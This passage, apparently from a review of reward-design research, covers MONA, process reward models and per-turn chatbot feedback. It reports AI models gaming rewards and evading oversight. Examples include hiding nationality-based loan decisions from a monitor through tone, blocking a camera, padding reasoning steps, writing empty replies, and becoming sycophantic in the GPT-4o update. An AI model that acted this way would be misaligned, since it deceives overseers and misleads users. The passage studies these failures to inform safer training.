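In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored higher without triggering the monitor, because it described the finances of applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone and then based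 its decision on the tone. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4 and showed no sign of using nationality.

### What the short horizon costs

A MONA agent can learn only the plans that its overseer recognises as promising. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that experts at first thought was a mistake. An overseer would have disapproved of the move, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it.

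Knox and Stone hoped that a farsighted agent might find a better policy than its trainer had in mind. Farquhar and colleagues treat the same ability as a risk, since a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may only score well because the reward is flawed. This isn't a problem in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. For most tasks, they think people will not always be able to tell a brilliant strategy from one that exploits a flawed reward. They considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

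MONA also doesn't prevent some kinds of cheating. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognises its own test cases and returns the stored answers, because that takes only one turn. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that an agent trained to be myopic might still learn to plan ahead, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA only removes the incentive to do so. Ordinary training doesn't always lead to an exploit, either. In the paper's auction game, agents trained the ordinary way experimented with collusion but settled on the same honest bidding as agents trained with MONA.

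The quality of the forecast matters most when the task is long. Farquhar and colleagues studied this in a grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the first box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. The overseer's approval came from a program that knew the intended solution. As the researchers added random errors to this approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, which made it more likely to block the camera.

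*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reuses this grid but replaces the perfect overseer with ones that learn what to approve. In the original data, the cheating rate was 91.5% under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA. The best learned overseer also kept cheating at zero, but its agent mostly failed to learn the task, doing it as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. These were small pilot runs with reduced training, so more training might close part of the gap, but they suggest that building an overseer whose forecasts are good enough will be harder than removing the incentive to cheat.

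### Why one group blames the forecast and the other relies on it

Both groups expect a model to exploit whatever it can influence, and they disagree because their tasks let it influence different things. In the shop, the chatbot can change what the customer expects but not whether the television has 8K resolution, so the outcome is a sound check and waiting for it removes the reward for exaggeration. In the coding task, the model writes the tests that later measure its program. It can therefore corrupt the outcome, and a judgement made before the outcome exists is safer.

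Discussing Liang and colleagues' method, Farquhar and colleagues describe flattery and exaggeration as cheating within a single step, and warn that feedback based on results encourages cheating over several steps. They tested such feedback in the loan task by passing each summary to a frozen copy of the model and using the score of the copy's decision as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy's decisions according to nationality, even though the agent was still myopic. They therefore prefer an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be without seeing what follows.

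That preference does not solve the problem in the shop. By their own analysis, a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets, for instance by making a rater believe an action will turn out well. They expect other methods to address this, such as giving overseers better tools for judging a single answer.

Hindsight has a similar gap. The simulator's facts don't depend on the chatbot's reply, but the customer's decision does, as the frozen copy's decision depended on the summary. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two suitable models cost $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the outcome looked fine, but the customer never learned that a cheaper model also had them. The purchase had a utility of 0.81 instead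 of 1.

Liang and colleagues could close this gap in their simulated shop by showing the judge every product's features, which they call oracle hindsight. Outside the simulation, a judge would need to know what would have happened if the person had followed different advice. The researchers also accept that a single simulated outcome may not be enough for a long task with many stages.

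## Can a language model be drawn into loops by rewards for steps or turns?

In standard RLHF, a model gets one reward for a whole answer, so it gains nothing by looping. But some developers also reward each step of a model's solution to a maths problem, and companies that run chatbots record users' reactions to each reply. A model trained to maximise the sum of such rewards could earn more by prolonging a task than by finishing it, as Fido does when he paces outside the door.

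### A history that only grows

A positive reward cycle brings an agent back to its starting state. A language model can't loop in this strict sense, because its state is the request plus everything it has written since. Even if it copies its third step word for word, the copy makes the state longer. Fido, by contrast, can loop because he can return to the near tile any number of times.

A model can still repeat a type of behaviour that earns a net reward each time. This earns more reward than finishing only if rewards arrive for each step or turn, the algorithm adds them up without heavy discounting, and the behaviour keeps earning reward after the scorer has seen it. Finishing must also cut off later rewards, which it normally does because a solution ends with its answer and many conversations end once the user has what they wanted.

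A cap on length limits the reward a model can gain from looping but leaves the incentive in place, just as Fido still made ten circuits before going in when he had a time limit. The growing history offers some protection, because a scorer that sees the whole text can detect that a step repeats an earlier one and give it no reward. Whether real scorers do this needs to be tested experimentally.

### Scoring each step of a solution

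A process reward model scores each intermediate step of a model's reasoning, whereas an outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Step scores are attractive because a long solution with a wrong answer may contain many correct steps and a single mistake, which an outcome reward can't locate.

The scorer learns from labelled steps, and human labels are expensive. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, note that the most widely used set, PRM800K, took 800,000 of them to cover only 12,000 problems. Other developers generate labels automatically. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a model write eight continuations from each step and labelled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer.

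An automatic label of this kind is a forecast, like the praise of a trainer who judges an action by where it will lead. It is easy to earn, because only one of eight attempts to finish from a given point has to succeed. If the model has a 30% chance of finishing correctly from that point, at least one attempt succeeds 94% of the time. The label also doesn't measure progress. An empty step leaves the chance of success roughly unchanged, so after a good start it gets the same label as a useful step.

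When developers use step scores to choose among finished solutions, they usually judge each solution by its worst step and pick the one whose lowest score is highest. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Summation* that training normally uses the ordinary return instead, crediting each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, weighted by γ. Under that rule, any extra step with a positive score raises the total.

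A designer can avoid positive scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward for a step as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. This is never above 0, so a model can't raise its total by padding. A step with a probability of 0.97 gets −0.03, and one with a probability of 0.12 gets −2.12. As in the maze with −1 for every move, the model then scores higher by stopping early unless the correct answer has its own reward.

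### What happens when the scores add up

Cheng and colleagues trained their scorer on the human labels in PRM800K. They illustrate the effect of summing its scores with one attempt at a maths problem, in which the model wrote three planning steps and six solution steps, and the scorer gave the faulty steps negative scores. The summed return in the table uses γ = 1. The last column shows their proposed alternative, which gives every step up to the worst one the worst score and gives later steps 0.

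| Step | Score | Return by summing | Return by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (solution) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (solution) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (solution) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (solution) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

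Training on the summed returns makes planning more likely and solving less likely. If the model had stopped after planning, it would have earned 2.71, more than the 2.54 it got for the whole attempt.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 problems. When the reward was the sum of the scores for each reasoning step, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five sets of maths problems, compared with 39.5% before training. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. In one example, the model had to calculate the sum of three trigonometric terms. It listed seven steps of strategy, ending with adding up the results, but never calculated anything.

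That model avoided work on which it expected to lose reward. Gao and colleagues saw behavior closer to Fido's pacing. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with a reward of up to 1 for each step and 5 for a correct answer, so six filler steps at 0.9 earned more than a correct answer. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Solve" (0.93) that did nothing to solve the problem, then wrote single words and an emoji. Even a step containing only the word "nothing" earned 0.13. The whole answer earned 146.42, which required more than 140 steps, since each could earn at most 1.

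This model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of difficult maths problems, fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and fell further after that. The same model reached 30.6% when trained only on whether its answers were correct.

One of the two scorers learned from human labels and the other from automatic ones, so the problem doesn't depend on who did the labelling. Other groups have reported similar behaviour. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), reward climbed quickly under two step scorers while the model's output became repetitive and its accuracy fell. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model rewarded for writing critiques that match human ones. Late in training it wrote the same critique repeatedly, and its reward for matching rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

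This is good evidence that a language model can exploit repeated rewards without returning to an earlier state. However, it comes mostly from small models solving maths problems. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues varied the discount factor, so their experiments can't show whether heavy discounting would protect a language model as it protected Knox and Stone's agents.

### Other ways to combine step scores

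Suppose a sound solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. A padded version adds 20 filler steps that score 0.95 each, and a third answer is a single polite, empty step that also scores 0.95. The table shows each answer's reward from step scores under different rules, excluding any reward for a correct answer.

| Rule | Sound solution | Padded solution | One empty step |
|---|---|---|---|
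| Sum | 2.40 | 21.40 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.7 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards strongly encourages padding, and averaging them still encourages it a little. Taking the minimum or using the clipping rule removes the incentive to pad, but both favour an answer that says nothing, since the safest way to avoid a bad step is to write hardly any steps.

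Cheng and colleagues found both effects when they used the minimum. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% with step scores alone and 48.3% with a reward for correct answers alone. With step scores, it also reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. At step 270, however, measured reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had learned to reply with phrases such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the scorer rates a step from the text before it, so the score can't reflect the fact that no solution will follow. The model is therefore rewarded in anticipation of work it never does.

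When Cheng and colleagues checked the final answer on 800 of the 8,000 problems and kept the minimum rule, training stayed stable and the average rose to 53.3%. An empty reply can't earn the reward for a correct answer, so it loses its advantage on those problems.

Gao and colleagues' clip rule subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with 0, so extra steps can never add reward, though bad steps can still reduce it. Their delta rule gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step, and gives the last step nothing. The later scores cancel when these rewards are added up, so the return from any step before the last is that step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer.

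The delta rule thus applies a discount factor of 0 to the step scores, as a myopic agent would, but counts the reward for the answer in full. It removes the gain from later padding but doesn't correct a scorer that gives filler high scores. A filler step that scores 0.97 is still favored over a hard step that scores 0.70 if the chance of a correct answer is the same after both.

In Gao and colleagues' tests on the small model, accuracy was 30.6% with a reward based on correct answers alone. Adding step scores gave 30.3% with clipping, 30.7% with delta and 31.4% with both. Clipping and delta prevented the damage, but the gain from step scores was small. Across six models, adding step scores with both remedies usually raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, and on one 7-billion-parameter model it slightly lowered accuracy on MATH.

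Penalising length was a weak defence. Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with lines such as "Step done" or with copies of a middle step. Even with a constant penalty per step, the padded versions earned higher returns than the originals. Dividing the return by the number of steps also failed when they repeated the final sentence enough times.

A potential-based reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged, would reward each step for the change in the estimated chance of success. Suppose the estimate is 0.3 at the start and 0.9 at the end. With γ = 1, the changes add up to 0.6 however many steps there are, and a filler step that leaves the estimate unchanged adds nothing. But the end state must have a score of 0, so the final step subtracts 0.9, and the total is −0.3 whether the solution is right or wrong. If a designer skips that subtraction, the model is rewarded for ending on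 text that looks likely to be right, even if it is wrong.

Rahman and colleagues made their labels without people or known answers, by having a model check each step 16 times and taking the majority vote. One of their rewards gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps that the scorer marked correct and 60% to the scorer's final verdict. That share can't exceed 100%, but a model with two wrong steps out of ten can raise it from 80% to 90% by adding ten trivial correct ones. The trained model broke simple arithmetic into smaller steps. On one problem, its solution grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at training step 270. This reward also gave the lowest accuracy of the four they compared.

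Another of their rewards, taken from earlier work, divided each step's score by the number of steps. The last step of a solution with ten correct steps earns only 0.1, while a correct solution written as a single step earns 1. The model learned to put everything in one step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also mentions studies in which models either added many correct but unnecessary steps or wrote extremely few.

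Rahman and colleagues also had the scorer check every step but used only its final verdict as the reward. Each answer then gets a single reward, so rewards can't add up across steps. On three sets of problems, this method reached 41.1%, compared with 38% for training on known answers. They reached 44.0% by rewarding correct steps only in solutions that did well and penalizing wrong steps only in solutions that did badly, but without a penalty on the number of steps, this method also made solutions grow longer throughout training.

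A model can also exploit a single score for the whole response. Before Rahman and colleagues restricted the format, the model learned to follow its attempt with an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The scorer graded the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy fell almost to zero. Since a model can exploit a reward without a loop, not every such failure should be counted as one.

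### Rewards for each turn

The same arithmetic applies to conversations. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet. A complete repair earns approval worth 1.0, and the user leaves. A friendly, partly useful reply earns 0.4, and the user writes again. Five such replies earn 2.0, twice as much as an immediate repair, and the chatbot can still repair the spreadsheet afterwards for another 1.0.

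With discounting, one partial reply followed by the repair is worth 0.4 + γ, so delaying the repair earns more than the immediate reward of 1.0 only when γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0, a partial reply is worth 0.4 and the repair is worth 1.0, so the chatbot repairs the spreadsheet immediately. The example also assumes that the user keeps approving partial replies. A person who sees the same half-answer for the third time may stop approving, which removes the gain from delay.

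The loop can appear only if the algorithm adds up approval across turns. Companies that have described their training on user reactions rate each reply separately. They treat the conversation so far as context and reward only the next reply, which makes the chatbot a myopic agent across turns.

Some researchers have deliberately trained dialogue systems to maximise total reward over a conversation. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey, describes one such system, which was trained with a simulated user. It received very low reward for replies such as "I don't know", because they were likely to end the conversation. The survey warns that two other parts of the reward favoured conversations that changed topic so often that people would find them hard to follow.

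Other researchers have rewarded conversation length directly. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), the reward for the nth reply in a conversation of N turns is γᴺ⁻ⁿN. With γ = 0.99, the first reply earns 4.80 if the conversation lasts five turns and 9.14 if it lasts ten. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also uses this reward and adds rewards for the number of words and characters in the user's answers.

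The clearest sign that training can lengthen conversations comes from the chatbot platform Chai. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a reward model that predicted whether the user would continue after a given message. Choosing messages by this prediction increased the average length of conversations much more than choosing them by a prediction of whether the user would ask for a different reply. This shows that a chatbot's words affect how long people stay, which a loop would require. It doesn't show approval turning into a loop by accident, because the designers wanted longer conversations.

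The Chai data also resemble Fido's training in that the feedback was mostly positive. Ratings were concentrated at the top of the scale, and very few messages got one star. Summing such ratings would work poorly, because almost any extra turn would raise the total.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on users' approval was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

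The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

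Immediate approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The episode is strong evidence that people can approve of a model's individual replies even when its developer soon judges its overall behaviour harmful. Similarly, the shoppers gave a chatbot high ratings until they learned what they had bought.

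The model's flattery is not evidence of a loop. OpenAI says that in training, the model writes a response to a prompt, reward signals rate the response, and highly rated responses become more likely. It does not mention adding up approval over a conversation. Flattery raises the reward for a single reply, so training can produce it even in a model that ignores future rewards. OpenAI also gives no figures for conversation length and no example of the model holding back an answer to keep someone talking.

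Even the role of the thumbs-up data is uncertain. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. A direct test would train the same model with and without the thumbs-up signal.

### Chatbots that said goodbye

Meta ran a similar comparison with another signal, the heart that people can attach to a reply from its chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies. They deliberately oversampled replies with hearts, which made up a tenth of the set but only about 0.1% of replies in ordinary use.

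The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three, but set the weight on predicted hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, the model wrote four candidate replies and learned from the one with the best score. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

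| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was a rise in hearts from about 0.100% to 0.128% of replies. The model's measured helpfulness fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. Its tone became more cheerful, but the average length of its replies hardly changed.

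Here, training on per-turn approval tended to make the chatbot end conversations rather than prolong them. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. When a user greeted the chatbot partway through one conversation, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day, and this reply got a high score. Han and colleagues trace this to their data. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one, so the reward model learned to score farewells highly.

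In some conversations, the version with the larger weight said goodbye turn after turn while the user kept the exchange going by typing gibberish. Adding up rewards doesn't explain this apparent loop, because the training scored each reply separately and a farewell got a high score each time the user wrote something unclear. Even a myopic agent will repeat a behaviour if it earns the most in every situation the agent meets.

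Han and colleagues suggest requiring a reply to be helpful before its predicted hearts count. They also want to study longer-term signals, such as whether people come back. In their data, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a user's first-day replies that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. This doesn't show that hearts make people return. A reward based on whether users return would also depend on future conversations, which per-reply training leaves out.

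The result is evidence that approval doesn't generally lengthen conversations, but it doesn't test an agent that adds up approval, and it depends on when people press the heart. If users had mostly reacted in the middle of a conversation, the same method might have taught the chatbot to keep it going. The evidence on closure consists of word counts and sample conversations, which are better evidence about the replies than about how long people stayed.

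*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026) comes closer to training over whole conversations. A model acted as a counsellor to a patient played by another language model, and training spread the reward over up to four replies. The reward model's score rose throughout training, while a separate measure of counselling quality improved at first and then declined. The counsellor had learned to put several questions in one reply and to offer the patient ready-made options.

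The counsellor picked up the same habits when it was trained on single replies, so it didn't need rewards from later turns to learn to ask more questions, even though questions could prolong a conversation. The limit of four replies also left little to gain from delay. To test whether rewards lead a model to prolong conversations, an experiment would have to let the model decide when to finish, give it a task it could complete early, and compare training on the total reward with training on the reward for each reply alone.
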